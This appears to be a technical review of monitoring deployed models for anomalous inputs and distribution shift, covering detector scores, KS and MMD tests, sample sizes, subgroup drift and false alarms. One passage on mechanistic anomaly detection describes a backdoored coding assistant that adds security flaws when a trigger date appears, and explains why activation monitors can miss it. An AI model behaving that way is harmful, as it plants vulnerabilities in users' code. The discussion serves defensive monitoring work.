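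Keser and colleagues tested whether the score was useful in practice by running three driving networks, all trained on Cityscapes, on images of Indian streets. They used the monitor's score to rank the images by how normal they were. For one network, the average overlap between predicted and correct regions was 43.6% on all images and 49.4% on the quarter ranked most normal. The score was therefore somewhat informative about errors, but a car would have to ignore three quarters of its images to get this improvement.

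The monitor also has to process images as fast as the camera supplies them. On a data-centre graphics card, the most accurate version of Grounding DINO processed 16 full-size images per second and the smallest version of CLIP processed 64. Keser and colleagues suggest checking only some frames or reducing the resolution.

### When the deployed model's own features fail

The driving network's features gave an AUROC below 0.5 for rain, so rainy images tended to lie closer to the reference set than normal ones did. The network may still have kept some information about rain, because GradNorm, a detector that uses the network's gradients, reached an AUROC of 0.99 for rain on the same network. A gradient measures how much a quantity, such as the training loss, would change if the network's numbers changed slightly. GradNorm also reached 0.98 for fog but failed on the added objects, with an AUROC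 of 0.45.

De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, found a similar difference for models that predict where nearby vehicles will go. They removed one kind of movement from the training data, such as right turns, and tested whether a monitor could recognise it later. Three standard detectors on the model's own features had these AUROCs:

| Movement absent from training | Kernel density | One-class support vector machine | Isolation forest | Gradient score |
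|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right turns | 0.561 | 0.564 | 0.610 | 0.713 |
| Left turns | 0.552 | 0.528 | 0.532 | 0.703 |
| High speeds | 0.708 | 0.616 | 0.654 | 0.792 |

The gradient score comes from an extra decoder that predicts the second half of a vehicle's past path from the first half. Because the second half has already happened, the monitor can compute the prediction loss immediately. It uses the size of that loss's gradient as the anomaly score.

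In a second test, the anomalies were drives in cities or weather absent from the training data. An autoencoder's reconstruction loss had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. The loss of De Vita and colleagues' own decoder reached only 0.51, but its gradient reached 0.71, so the gradient contained information that the loss alone did not.

Sometimes the features contain little useful information. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on networks that predict the properties of materials. The best unsupervised detector had an average AUROC of 0.531, whereas such methods commonly exceed 0.85 on image benchmarks. On the data sets where detection was hardest to improve, simple classifiers averaged about 0.60 even when trained on labelled examples of normal and anomalous materials. But results varied widely, and AUROC was close to 1 in some settings.

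### The argument that detectors answer the wrong questions

Li and colleagues argue that better formulas cannot fix the basic problem with detectors built on classifiers, which is that their scores don't measure the probability that an input came from a different distribution. A feature-based score measures whether the input's features are far from those of the training data, and an output-based score measures whether the model is uncertain which known class to choose.

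A classifier's uncertainty is an imperfect sign that an input is unfamiliar. An ordinary ImageNet photograph that shows objects from several classes makes a classifier uncertain, although it is a normal input. A classifier can also assign an unfamiliar object to a known class with high confidence. Averaged over 14 models, detectors using output-based scores accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images when they accepted 95% of normal ones.

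To find out why feature-based scores fail, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both normal and unfamiliar inputs. They call it an oracle because a real monitor has no examples of the unfamiliar inputs it will receive. The classifier's errors show how much the two sets of features overlap. Li and colleagues call these errors irreducible, although a classifier with a curved boundary might separate some inputs that a linear one cannot.

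The Mahalanobis distance did worse than the oracle, partly because it also counts differences in irrelevant directions. Li and colleagues applied PCA to both normal and unfamiliar features and kept the number of components that worked best. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the components that worked best for one collection of unfamiliar images made detection of others worse, so an operator who does not know what will change cannot choose the right ones in advance.

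It is also unclear whether to divide by the variance in each direction. Doing so helped with the tissue images in *MaRS*, but Li and colleagues found that detection on the features of an ImageNet classifier improved steadily as they moved from the true covariance matrix towards one that treats all directions alike, even though this described the normal data less well.

A better description of normal data can make a worse detector. Suppose normal inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and anomalies follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. A perfect model of the normal data ranks inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Ranking them by value, with higher values treated as more anomalous, gives about 0.92 because the anomalies tend to lie on the right. Li and colleagues point out that a model with its mean far to the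 left produces this better ranking despite describing the normal data very poorly. But choosing such a model requires already knowing something about the anomalies.

Li and colleagues also examined several proposed remedies:

- **Combining features and outputs.** ViM and similar methods did not consistently beat simpler scores.
- **Larger models and more data.** The largest model they tested, pretrained on images from the internet, still had more than 5% error from overlapping features on a hard collection.
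- **Training on examples of anomalies.** A network with an extra class for cups and skyscrapers recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which resembled one of its normal classes, porcupines.
- **Training the model to be uncertain about outliers.** This improved detection of most unfamiliar classes but lowered accuracy by over 10% on images with covariate shift.

The last result matters if the operator wants the model to keep working despite a shift. A good classifier should give the same answer when a photograph is slightly blurred, so its outputs are a poor signal of blur.

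### Information that a monitor has but cannot find

Balachandran (2026) presents the results in *Decodable but Not Detectable* as a complement to this argument. He first found that some apparent failures come from badly designed tests. In a collection of scanned documents, a detector had an AUROC of 0.326 when memos were the anomalies. But the reference set also contained memos, so the detector was right to treat them as normal. After he removed the memos and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

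Balachandran then tested 19 settings without this flaw. When trained with labels, a linear classifier separated normal from anomalous inputs with AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without labels matched it. This supports Li and colleagues' finding that features often contain the relevant difference but don't indicate which direction matters.

Rozumnyi and colleagues found the same pattern with models that match images to text. They scored each of their 655 photographs by how well it matched the 1,000 ImageNet class names compared with a list of other names. With a general list of words, the models accepted an average of 74.6% of the unfamiliar images. That fell to 58.6% with names that a language model had generated as close relatives of each ImageNet class, and to 13.8% with the correct names of the unfamiliar objects.

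An operator cannot list every possible anomaly but may know some likely ones. For example, a hospital could list the body parts and types of scan that its chest classifier should never receive. A monitor designed around such a list detects the listed anomalies more accurately but is less general.

These results are compatible with the near-perfect scores in the driving benchmark. Thick fog changes much of an image in a consistent way, so even a general measure of difference can detect it, but a fish of the wrong species differs from a known class in only a few details. Li and colleagues' objection is therefore strongest for new classes that resemble old ones and weaker for large changes in the scene.

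### Choosing a reference set for a language model

The meaning of "unlike the training data" is less clear for a chatbot. Large language models learn from much of the web, so almost any prompt resembles some of their training text. A request for a poem is hardly new to the model, but it may be very unusual for a bank's customer-service assistant. A customer may also ask an ordinary question about a product launched after the training data was collected.

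The full training data would also be impractical as a reference set. Developers often keep it private, and storing 4,096 features at four bytes each for a billion texts would take about 16 terabytes. An operator can instead use a trusted set, such as several thousand past requests that staff have checked. The anomaly score then measures how much a new request differs from those, but doesn't directly measure whether the model can answer it.

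The operator can compute features with a separate text-embedding model or use the chatbot's own activations, which are the numbers in its inner layers. A language model produces a list of activations for each token, which is a word or part of a word. To get one list per prompt, a monitor can average the lists across tokens or use only the last token's list.

Averaging activations over a prompt's tokens can hide a short anomaly. Suppose a strange instruction takes up 10 of a prompt's 500 tokens and raises one activation by 5 units at each of them. The average over the prompt rises by only 0.1. Scoring every token separately avoids this dilution but creates more chances for false alarms. If the monitor flags 1% of normal tokens, a normal 500-token prompt gets five flags on average, so the operator would need a much stricter threshold.

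### Results on text

Detecting unfamiliar inputs with smaller language models has worked in some experiments and failed in others. Balachandran adapted LayoutLMv3, a model that reads scanned pages, to sort documents by type, each time leaving one type out of the training data. The Mahalanobis distance on its features detected the missing type with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94. He repeated the procedure with RoBERTa, a text model, on newsgroup posts. When the missing topic was Apple hardware, every detector that used no labels scored between 0.51 and 0.60, while a classifier trained with labels reached 0.88. The missing topic was probably hard to recognise because the other topics include PC hardware.

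Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Thresholds on uncertainty-based scores that accepted 95% of normal examples also accepted more than 95% of examples from SNLI and more than 92% from QNLI, two other datasets. Accepting the SNLI examples may be harmless, because they involve the same task with different sentences. QNLI involves a different task, deciding whether a sentence answers a question, so a monitor should ideally flag its examples.

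These models are much smaller than current chatbots and adapted to narrow tasks. A larger model may have features that separate more topics, as larger vision models do. But more features also mean more directions irrelevant to any particular anomaly, so detecting anomalies without labels would not necessarily be easier with a larger model.

### Comparing how a model reaches its answer

Mechanistic anomaly detection uses these scores to try to flag cases where a model produces its answer by an unusual internal process, even if the prompt and the answer both look ordinary. Suppose somebody has tampered with a coding assistant's training data so that the assistant adds a security flaw whenever a comment contains a certain date. A prompt with that date would look normal to a text monitor, but it might produce unusual activations.

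In the simplest version, the operator records activations while the model handles a trusted set of prompts, fits a PCA, Mahalanobis or LOF monitor to them, and scores the activations for each new prompt. This works only if the trusted set does not contain the behaviour the monitor should detect. Otherwise the monitor will treat that behaviour as normal, as happened with Balachandran's memos. The unusual process must also change the activations in a way that the chosen score can separate from ordinary variation.

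The second assumption is hard to check. A new topic or an unfamiliar language can change many activations at once, while a hidden trigger may change only a few. An unweighted distance could then give a harmless prompt on a new topic a higher score than a prompt containing the trigger. The operator could add more topics and languages to the trusted set, but this would widen the range of activations treated as normal and could make the trigger harder to detect.

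## Detecting small shifts by testing groups of inputs

A worn sensor may add a little noise to every X-ray a clinic takes. No single image stands out, and a monitor that scores images one at a time flags barely more than before. A two-sample test can detect such a shift by comparing a window of recent inputs with the reference set. An average over many inputs varies much less by chance than a single score, so a small change in the average becomes noticeable.

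### How many inputs a small shift requires

Suppose anomaly scores on normal data follow a Gaussian distribution, and a shift raises their mean by 0.1 standard deviations without changing their spread. In units of that standard deviation, the difference between a random shifted score and a random normal one has mean 0.1 and standard deviation √2. It is positive about 53% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.53, barely better than chance. A threshold at the 95th percentile of normal scores would flag 6.1% of inputs instead of 5%. A clinic that takes 300 X-rays a day would get about 18 daily flags instead of 15, but the daily count already varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 4.

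The average of n independent scores has a standard deviation of 1/√n. To detect a shift of δ standard deviations 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate, a test of the average needs

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / δ)²

inputs. Normal averages lie more than 1.96 of their own standard deviations from the mean 5% of the time, and the extra 0.84 makes the shifted average exceed that limit 80% of the time.

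| Shift in the mean score, in standard deviations | AUROC for single inputs | Inputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 785 |
| 0.05 | 0.51 | 3,140 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 78,500 |

Halving the shift quadruples the number of inputs needed to detect it. The clinic would collect 785 images in less than three days, but 78,500 would take almost nine months.

Counting flags instead of averaging scores discards information. The clinic would need about 3,200 images, four times as many, to distinguish a 6.1% flag rate from a 5% rate with the same reliability.

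The formula also assumes that the operator knows the normal mean exactly. If the operator estimates it from r held-out reference inputs, the window size n must satisfy 1/n + 1/r = 1/785. With 10,000 reference inputs, a window of about 850 inputs is enough. With 1,000, the window must hold about 3,650, and with 785 or fewer, no window is large enough. Correlated inputs, such as consecutive video frames, require even larger windows.

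### From compressed inputs to a decision

A single score can miss a shift that changes the inputs in some other way, so many monitors compare several compressed coordinates at once. The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the normal data into two parts and fit the compression on one of them.
2. Compress the other part and the window of new inputs in the same way.
3. Compute a statistic that measures how much the two compressed sets differ.
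4. Compute the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if both sets come from the same distribution. Raise an alarm if it is below a chosen level, usually 0.05.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares two sets of single numbers. Let F(z) be the share of a set that is at most z. The statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

D = max |F_ref(z) − F_win(z)| over all z

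If the reference values are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the window holds 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, the gap reaches its maximum at z = 3, where 60% of the reference values and none of the window values are at or below z, so D = 0.6. With so few values, a gap at least this large would arise by chance 36% of the time. For large sets, D would exceed about 1.36 · √(1/n + 1/r) by chance only 5% of the time. This limit is 0.061 for 1,000 values in each set.

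Shifting the mean of a normal distribution by 0.1 standard deviations produces a maximum gap of about 0.04 between the old and new cumulative distributions. The KS test's rejection threshold falls to 0.04 at about 2,300 values in each set, whereas a test of the means detects the same shift 80% of the time with 1,570 per set. But the KS test also responds to differences in spread or shape that leave the mean unchanged.

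Testing 32 coordinates separately also raises the overall false-alarm rate. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate and the coordinates are independent, at least one test gives a false alarm in 81% of normal windows. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so the monitor raises an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. This keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5% whether or not the coordinates are independent. With 1,000 values in each set, the correction raises the limit on D from 0.061 to 0.085. For 3,072 raw pixel values the limit would be 0.108, so it rises only slowly as tests are added.

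Testing each coordinate separately cannot detect a change in how the coordinates vary together, such as the reversed correlation in NannyML's butterfly data. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) compared tests on five families of artificial data streams with pure concept drift. In two families, the column-by-column KS test missed every change, while tests that combined the columns detected every change. But the label was one of the columns, so these results do not apply to a monitor without labels.

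### Testing all coordinates together

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole lists of coordinates. It starts from a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. A common choice is

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / γ²)

which is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for distant ones. The width γ determines which distances count as close, and many implementations base it on the median distance between inputs. The statistic is

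MMD² = (average k within the reference set) + (average k within the window) − 2 · (average k between them)

If the reference values are 0 and 1, the window holds 2 and 3, and γ = 1, then the average similarity is 0.37 within each set and 0.10 between them, so MMD² is about 0.53. With this kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so a large enough sample would reveal any difference, including a changed correlation.

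A permutation test gives the p-value. The software pools the two sets, then randomly splits the pool in two and recomputes MMD², perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value at least as large as the original, the monitor raises an alarm.

Computing MMD takes about two million comparisons for two sets of 1,000 inputs and about 200 million for two sets of 10,000. Random Fourier features avoid this growth by converting each input to the values of a few hundred random waves, then comparing the two sets' average values. In Pullu and colleagues' tests, this approximation took a median of 2.7 seconds on windows of 2.75 million rows, with the work spread over many processors. Exact MMD took 36 seconds on samples of 3,000 rows.

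### Why more dimensions weaken a test

Since MMD can in principle detect any difference, compressing the inputs first might seem unnecessary. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, explain why it can still help. They consider two normal distributions in d dimensions with variance 1 in every direction, whose means differ by 1 in one dimension and agree in all others. The extra dimensions contain no information about the shift. With γ = √d, which is about what the median distance gives,

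MMD² ≈ 1 / (e · (d + 2))

where e ≈ 2.718. MMD² is then about 0.011 for 32 dimensions and 0.00012 for 3,072, roughly 90 times smaller. A much narrower kernel makes it shrink exponentially. The chance variation in the estimate shrinks too, but more slowly, so the test's power, the probability that it detects the shift, falls. By a rough calculation, the number of inputs needed grows with √d, so 3,072 dimensions would take about ten times as many as 32.

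Earlier experiments seemed to show that MMD works well in high dimensions. Reddi and colleagues attribute this partly to the kind of shift tested. If the mean moves by 1 in every dimension, each added dimension provides more evidence of the shift, so power hardly falls. They argue that a fair comparison should keep the total evidence, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, fixed as dimensions are added.

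Monitors encounter both widespread and localized shifts. Brightening an image changes every pixel, so a test that uses all of them loses little sensitivity. A small scratch on the lens changes only a few pixels, and the rest just add noise. Compression helps in that case if it keeps the few directions that changed, but the operator usually cannot know beforehand which directions will change.

### The comparison in *Failing Loudly*

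Much later work builds on a comparison by Rabanser and colleagues. They used MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's colour photographs, with 10,000 held-out normal images from each as the reference set. Their methods included four ways of compressing each image to 32 numbers: PCA, a trained autoencoder, an autoencoder with random weights, and a random projection, which adds and subtracts randomly chosen pixels. They also used the deployed classifier's soft outputs (its probabilities for the ten classes) and hard outputs (only the predicted class). In addition, they trained a domain classifier to tell reference images from new ones and tested whether it did better than chance on held-out images.

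The simulated shifts were noise; rotating, moving and enlarging images; removing images of one class; adversarial inputs; and combinations of these. Each shift affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images, and most came in three strengths. The windows held 10 to 10,000 images. The table shows the percentage of shifts that each method detected at a 5% false-alarm rate. The first four columns use KS tests with the Bonferroni correction, except in the last two rows, which need other tests.

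| Representation | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | MMD, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 3 | 36 | 54 | 72 | 55 |
| PCA coordinates | 11 | 36 | 54 | 63 | 55 |
| Random projection | 15 | 27 | 55 | 68 | 54 |
| Untrained autoencoder | 12 | 33 | 56 | 77 | 61 |
| Trained autoencoder | 18 | 38 | 55 | 69 | 59 |
| Classifier's soft outputs | 19 | 47 | 70 | 79 | 50 |
| Classifier's hard outputs | 3 | 22 | 46 | 57 | – |
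| Domain classifier | 1 | 21 | 51 | 67 | – |

The soft outputs, which a deployed classifier computes anyway, did best with KS tests at every sample size. Lipton and colleagues had proposed comparing a classifier's outputs to detect label shift, and Rabanser and colleagues found that this also worked for many shifts that break the label-shift assumption. The hard outputs did much worse, since they discard the classifier's confidence. With MMD, however, the untrained autoencoder did best and the soft outputs did worst.

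MMD had no clear overall advantage over separate tests, even though it can detect changes in correlation that they miss. This surprised Rabanser and colleagues, given the heavy correction applied to the separate tests. They ran MMD only on windows of up to 1,000 images because of the computation it requires.

PCA detected 63% of shifts with 10,000 images, fewer than the tests on raw pixels, possibly in part because it discards most noise. Independent noise on 3,072 pixel values adds equal variance in every direction, so the 32 directions that PCA keeps contain only about 1% of it. Normal images also vary most in those directions, which makes a little extra variance hard to notice. The other 99% of the noise ends up in the reconstruction error, which this comparison did not test.

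The kind of shift mattered more than the method. The next table shows the detection rates for soft outputs with KS tests.

| Shift | 100 images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small noise | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Medium noise | 13% | 23% | 37% |
| Large noise | 63% | 87% | 100% |
| One class partly or wholly removed | 7% | 40% | 70% |
| Small rotation, movement and zoom | 30% | 70% | 93% |
| Medium rotation, movement and zoom | 67% | 90% | 100% |
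| Large rotation, movement and zoom | 70% | 97% | 100% |
| Adversarial inputs | 43% | 83% | 90% |
| Medium image change, one class removed | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Medium image change, only one class left | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each kind of shift had 30 tests (two data sets, three fractions of affected images and five random splits), so differences of a few percentage points mean little. The 10% detection rate for small noise is three detections in 30, barely above the false-alarm rate. This noise had a standard deviation of 1, presumably on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255. A classifier may well give the same answers with or without it, in which case its outputs contain no sign of the shift and missing it does no harm.

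Tests on large samples can detect unintended differences. MNIST's standard split into training and test images is supposed to be random, but Rabanser and colleagues' tests flagged it as a shift. Many of the most unusual images were sixes, which tilt slightly to the right in the training set and are more open in the test set. A KS test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, below the threshold of 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ after correcting for 784 pixels.

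### Why an untrained autoencoder did so well

With 10,000 images, the autoencoder with random weights detected 77% of shifts and the trained one detected 69%. Their KS results were closer with smaller windows. With MMD, the untrained one did as well or better at nearly every window size.

This is less surprising given that the tests used only the encoder's 32 coordinates and never rebuilt an image. A coordinate can help detect a shift whenever the shift changes that coordinate's distribution. A random encoder mixes many pixels into each coordinate, so a change almost anywhere in the image affects every coordinate somewhat. A trained encoder instead uses its coordinates for whatever helps rebuild normal images. It may learn to ignore noise, for example, because noise is unpredictable and copying it would use up space in the bottleneck.

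The result suggests trying random coordinates, which need no training, as a baseline before training a compression for a two-sample test. Other kinds of monitor may still need training. For example, an untrained network rebuilds every image badly, so its reconstruction error would be a poor anomaly score.

### When only some inputs have changed

A shift that affects only a fraction f of the inputs moves the average score f times as much as one that affects all of them, so the number of inputs needed to detect it grows as 1/f². If 50 inputs are enough to detect a shift that affects every input, the same shift should take about 200 to detect when it affects half of the inputs, and 5,000 when it affects a tenth.

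Pullu and colleagues repeated part of the *Failing Loudly* experiments, and their results for noise fit this rule well. The median p-value of the KS tests on raw pixels dropped below 0.05 at 50 images when all of them had noise, at 200 when half did, and at 10,000 when a tenth did. They tested no size between 1,000 and 10,000. For rotated, moved and enlarged images, it dropped below 0.05 at 200 images when all were changed and at 500 when half were. With a tenth changed, none of the three tests reached 0.05 at any size. Their detection rates differed from the original ones by 3 to 5 percentage points on average, so the older findings seem to hold for the methods they repeated.

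In the original experiments, the soft outputs detected these percentages of shifts:

| Share of images changed | 100 images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25 | 54 | 66 |
| 50% | 53 | 72 | 85 |
| 100% | 64 | 84 | 86 |

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection may suit the 10% case better. That depends on how far the changed inputs move. Suppose 1% of inputs change and their scores rise by 4 standard deviations. The average score rises by only 0.04 standard deviations, so a test of averages needs about 4,900 inputs to detect the shift. A monitor could instead count scores above a strict threshold that only 0.1% of normal inputs exceed. A window of 500 inputs would contain an average of 0.5 such scores without the shift and 4.6 with it. An alarm triggered by three or more would detect the shift 84% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 1.4%.

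Counting flags is efficient when a few inputs shift a lot but inefficient when every input shifts slightly, as in the X-ray example. An operator who does not know which kind of shift to expect can run both tests and split the allowed false-alarm rate between them.

### Aerial photographs from a different source

*Failing Loudly* mostly used artificial changes to small images. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* used aerial photographs from separately collected data sets, and its intended setting was a drone on a search mission. Classifiers learned to recognise types of scene in one data set, RESISC45, and were then given images of the same types from two others, UCMerced and AID.

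The shift lowered accuracy in every case. On UCMerced, accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4% for a ResNet-18, from 98.4% to 88.2% for a larger ResNet-50, and from 98.8% to 91.5% for a vision transformer. The losses on AID were smaller, between 4.5 and 9.3 percentage points.

Six single-input scores computed from the ResNet-18 separated UCMerced images from normal ones with AUROCs between 0.713 and 0.773, and the Mahalanobis distance performed best. At thresholds that caught 95% of shifted images, the scores also flagged 83% to 88% of normal ones, which would make them useless as alarms for individual images.

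The study also ran eight tests from the Alibi Detect and NannyML libraries on windows of 16, 32 and 64 images. Larger windows generally improved detection. The Cramér–von Mises test, a relative of the KS test that adds up the gaps between the two curves instead of taking the largest, did well even with 16 images. NannyML's Hellinger distance test detected few shifts with small windows. The ranking of the tests changed with the network and the target collection, so a test that worked on one shift was not always reliable on another.

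The arithmetic above makes it plausible that such small windows succeed, even though the scores are poor at judging single photographs. If the single-input scores were normally distributed with equal spread, AUROCs of 0.713 to 0.773 would correspond to shifts of about 0.8 to 1.06 standard deviations. Averaging 7 to 13 scores would then detect the shift 80% of the time.

Testing inputs in groups delays detection because the window must fill before any computation starts. A drone that takes one photograph per second needs 16 seconds to fill a window of 16 and just over a minute to fill one of 64. The study's measurements leave out this waiting time because it depends on the application.

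The study measured success on windows by the share of shifted windows that a test flagged. This measure does not count false alarms on normal windows, so an oversensitive test would score well. The study also included neither PCA reconstruction error nor LOF, so it does not show how well those scores would work when pooled over a window.

### Learning which differences to look for

The compressions so far are fixed before any new data arrive, but a test can also learn from the new data what has changed. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, compared three methods on 130,486 photographs of the retina from a diabetes screening programme. The first applied the KS test to the deployed classifier's soft outputs. The second used MMD with a kernel learned by a neural network. The third trained a domain classifier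 on some of the old and new images, then compared its average outputs on the remaining old and new images.

The shifts were changes in the mix of patients or images. For example, the patients at a new clinic might all have other eye diseases as well. The table shows how often the domain classifier detected each of four shifts after training on 1,000 images each from the original and shifted data.

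| Shift | 10 test images | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other eye diseases present | 36% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Lower image quality | 14% | 47% | 81% | 100% |
| Ethnicity | 39% | 72% | 84% | 93% |
| Sex | 6% | 4% | 8% | 4% |

The detection rate for a shift in patients' sex is no better than the 5% false-alarm rate. Doctors cannot see a patient's sex in a retinal photograph. But with 30,000 training images, the domain classifier detected this shift 79% of the time with 500 test images, and neither of the other methods detected it. Detecting photographs of worse quality than any in the original data took only 100 training images and about 50 test images.

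Domain classifiers did poorly on small windows in *Failing Loudly* but best overall here. These findings are consistent because a domain classifier must use part of the window for training. A window of 100 images gives it too few to learn from, but with thousands it can find a subtle difference that a fixed compression may have discarded. This makes the method practical for a screening programme that collects thousands of photographs before each test, but not for a drone.

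### Rare subgroups

The retinal shifts are hard to detect for a different reason than small noise. Every new image resembles images already in the reference set, as in the pneumonia outbreak. Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2023) call these subgroup shifts in *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images*.

Such shifts can matter to patients, since the 2024 retinal classifier detected between 50% and 79% of the cases that need a specialist, depending on the patients' ethnicity. The tests detected a switch to a single ethnic group more easily when that group was rare in the reference set. Latin American patients were the majority in that set, and only the domain classifier could detect a switch to them alone, when trained on 2,000 images.

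These experiments replaced the whole stream with one subgroup. A change within a subgroup is much harder to detect when the rest of the stream stays the same. Suppose infants make up 2% of a clinic's patients and a new cot mount blurs their X-rays, raising their anomaly scores by 1 standard deviation. The average over all patients rises by only 0.02 standard deviations, so a test on all patients needs about 19,600 images, or 65 days at 300 a day. A test on infants alone needs 8 images, which the clinic would collect in less than two days.

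*TRIAGE*, a review of how to evaluate clinical AI, warns that stable overall figures can conceal drift within vulnerable groups. If the clinic records group membership, it can address this by monitoring each group separately. This requires few extra images. Even with a Bonferroni correction for 50 groups, 18 images of infants would be enough. But the operator has to think of the groups in advance, and important ones may be unrecorded or unknown. For example, the clinic might record patients' ages but not which mount held them.

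### Slow drift

A monitor can compare each window with a fixed reference set or with the data just before it. The second approach adapts to harmless seasonal changes, but it can miss slow drift.

Suppose scores at the clinic rise by 0.001 standard deviations a day, so each week's 2,100 images score an average of 0.007 standard deviations higher than the previous week's. A test at the 5% level comparing consecutive weeks then raises an alarm in about 5.6% of weeks, almost the same as without drift. The alarm rate stays the same even after a year, when scores have risen by 0.37 standard deviations. After about two months, a test comparing one week's images with a large, fixed reference set would have an 80% chance of detecting the drift. Regularly replacing the reference set with recent data would make the drift hard to detect again.

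Testing each week separately also discards the evidence from earlier weeks. A control chart can accumulate it. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends such charts for clinical AI because a careful design keeps false alarms below a chosen rate while minimising the delay. One type, the cumulative sum chart, updates a running total after each window:

S_new = max(0, S_old + z − 0.5)

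Here z is the window's average score minus the reference mean, divided by the standard deviation of such averages. In normal weeks z averages zero, so the total keeps falling back to zero, but during a drift it grows. With an alarm at S = 5, the chart would detect the clinic's drift in about the seventh week. If the weekly values are independent and normally distributed, the chart would give a false alarm less than once in ten years, whereas a separate weekly test at the 5% level gives one every 20 weeks.

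Pullu and colleagues tested gradual changes against a fixed reference, using 137.5 million rows from the recommendation system of Trendyol, a Turkish online marketplace. They added an artificial label to each row and changed how it depended on the other columns. MMD with random Fourier features flagged 95% of the affected windows when the change was sudden and 71% when it was gradual, because the earliest windows of a gradual change contained few altered rows. Each rate is based on only 21 affected windows, so their uncertainty ranges overlap. The false-alarm rate was about 3%.

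In a weaker version of each scenario, the same test detected nothing, even with windows of 2.75 million rows. The weak sudden change raised the share of positive labels from about 22% to 22.6%. With 100,000 reference rows, chance error in that share is about 0.13 percentage points, so a test of the label column alone could have detected the change if nothing else varied. But windows from a live system also differ for ordinary reasons, and the alarm threshold had to allow for those differences. Larger windows reduce chance error but not these real differences, so beyond a certain size they do not help.

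The column-by-column KS test failed in the opposite way, raising an alarm for every window. Two columns held identification numbers, whose distribution differed between the reference sample and each window whether or not there was drift. Their D was about 0.20, compared with about 0.06 for the label and a corrected limit of roughly 0.02 for samples of this size. Removing these columns or drawing both samples the same way might have prevented this, but Pullu and colleagues left those checks to later work.

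### Shifts that the compression removes

If a shift leaves the distribution of the compressed inputs unchanged, testing more inputs doesn't help detect it. In the earlier PCA example with two variables, a KS test on the coordinate along the diagonal would be no better at detecting a shift at right angles to the diagonal with a million inputs than with ten.

Summarizing a whole window of inputs can also hide a shift. *How fine a change can moments see?* (2026) constructed a change in text embeddings that left their covariance matrix exactly the same. A score that compares covariance matrices had an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.66 for embeddings with 384 to 1,024 dimensions. On the same data, the Mahalanobis distance reached at least 0.98 and nearest-neighbour distance at least 0.91, so the embeddings still contained plenty of evidence of the change.

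Compression can also remove only part of a shift, as PCA does with noise that falls mostly outside its coordinates. Testing the reconstruction error as well is a precaution that barely reduces the sensitivity of the other tests. With 32 coordinates, it adds a 33rd KS test, and the stricter Bonferroni correction raises the threshold for D by only about 0.2%.

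## False alarms, harmless shifts and evidence from systems in use

Suppose a model receives a million inputs a day, and 100 of them are anomalous. A monitor that detects 95% of anomalies and has a 5% false-alarm rate flags 95 of the 100. It also flags 5% of the 999,900 normal inputs, or about 50,000, so only about 0.2% of its alarms are correct. If a person needs ten seconds to check an alarm, checking them all takes about 139 hours, or more than 17 eight-hour workdays.

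### Why a good score can give mostly false alarms

Let p be the share of inputs that are anomalous, d the share of anomalies the monitor detects, and f the false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are right, called the precision, is

precision = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

When anomalies are rare, precision depends mainly on the false-alarm rate, f. Raising the detection rate, d, from 95% to 100% would add five correct alarms a day to the 50,000 false ones. For half of the alarms to be correct at 95% detection, f would have to fall to about 0.01%, or one false alarm per 10,000 normal inputs.

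A stricter threshold lowers f but also misses more anomalies. If the scores of normal and anomalous inputs follow normal distributions with equal spread, a monitor that detects 95% of anomalies at a 5% false-alarm rate has an AUROC of 0.99. At a threshold with a 0.01% false-alarm rate, the same monitor detects only 33 of the 100 anomalies and gives 100 false alarms, so about one alarm in four is correct. Such a threshold is hard to set because only about 10 of 100,000 held-out normal inputs would exceed it.

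The operator could choose to act only when two monitors both flag an input. If their errors were independent, about 90 anomalies and 2,500 normal inputs would trigger both, raising precision to 3.5%. The gain is smaller with real monitors, because a rare but normal input, such as an infant's X-ray among adult ones, is likely to get a high score from both.

The same monitor's alarms are much more likely to be correct during a widespread fault. If a broken sensor corrupts 100,000 of the million inputs, the monitor raises 95,000 correct alarms and 45,000 false ones, so 68% of its alarms are correct. A sudden jump in the number of alarms is therefore better evidence of a problem than any single alarm.

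### False alarms that accumulate over time

Testing windows of inputs instead of single inputs requires fewer tests, but a monitor that runs for years still performs many. With a daily test at the 5% level and no shift, the chance of at least one false alarm is 51% after two weeks and 99% after three months. If a real shift occurs once a year, the operator gets about 18 false alarms for each correct one.

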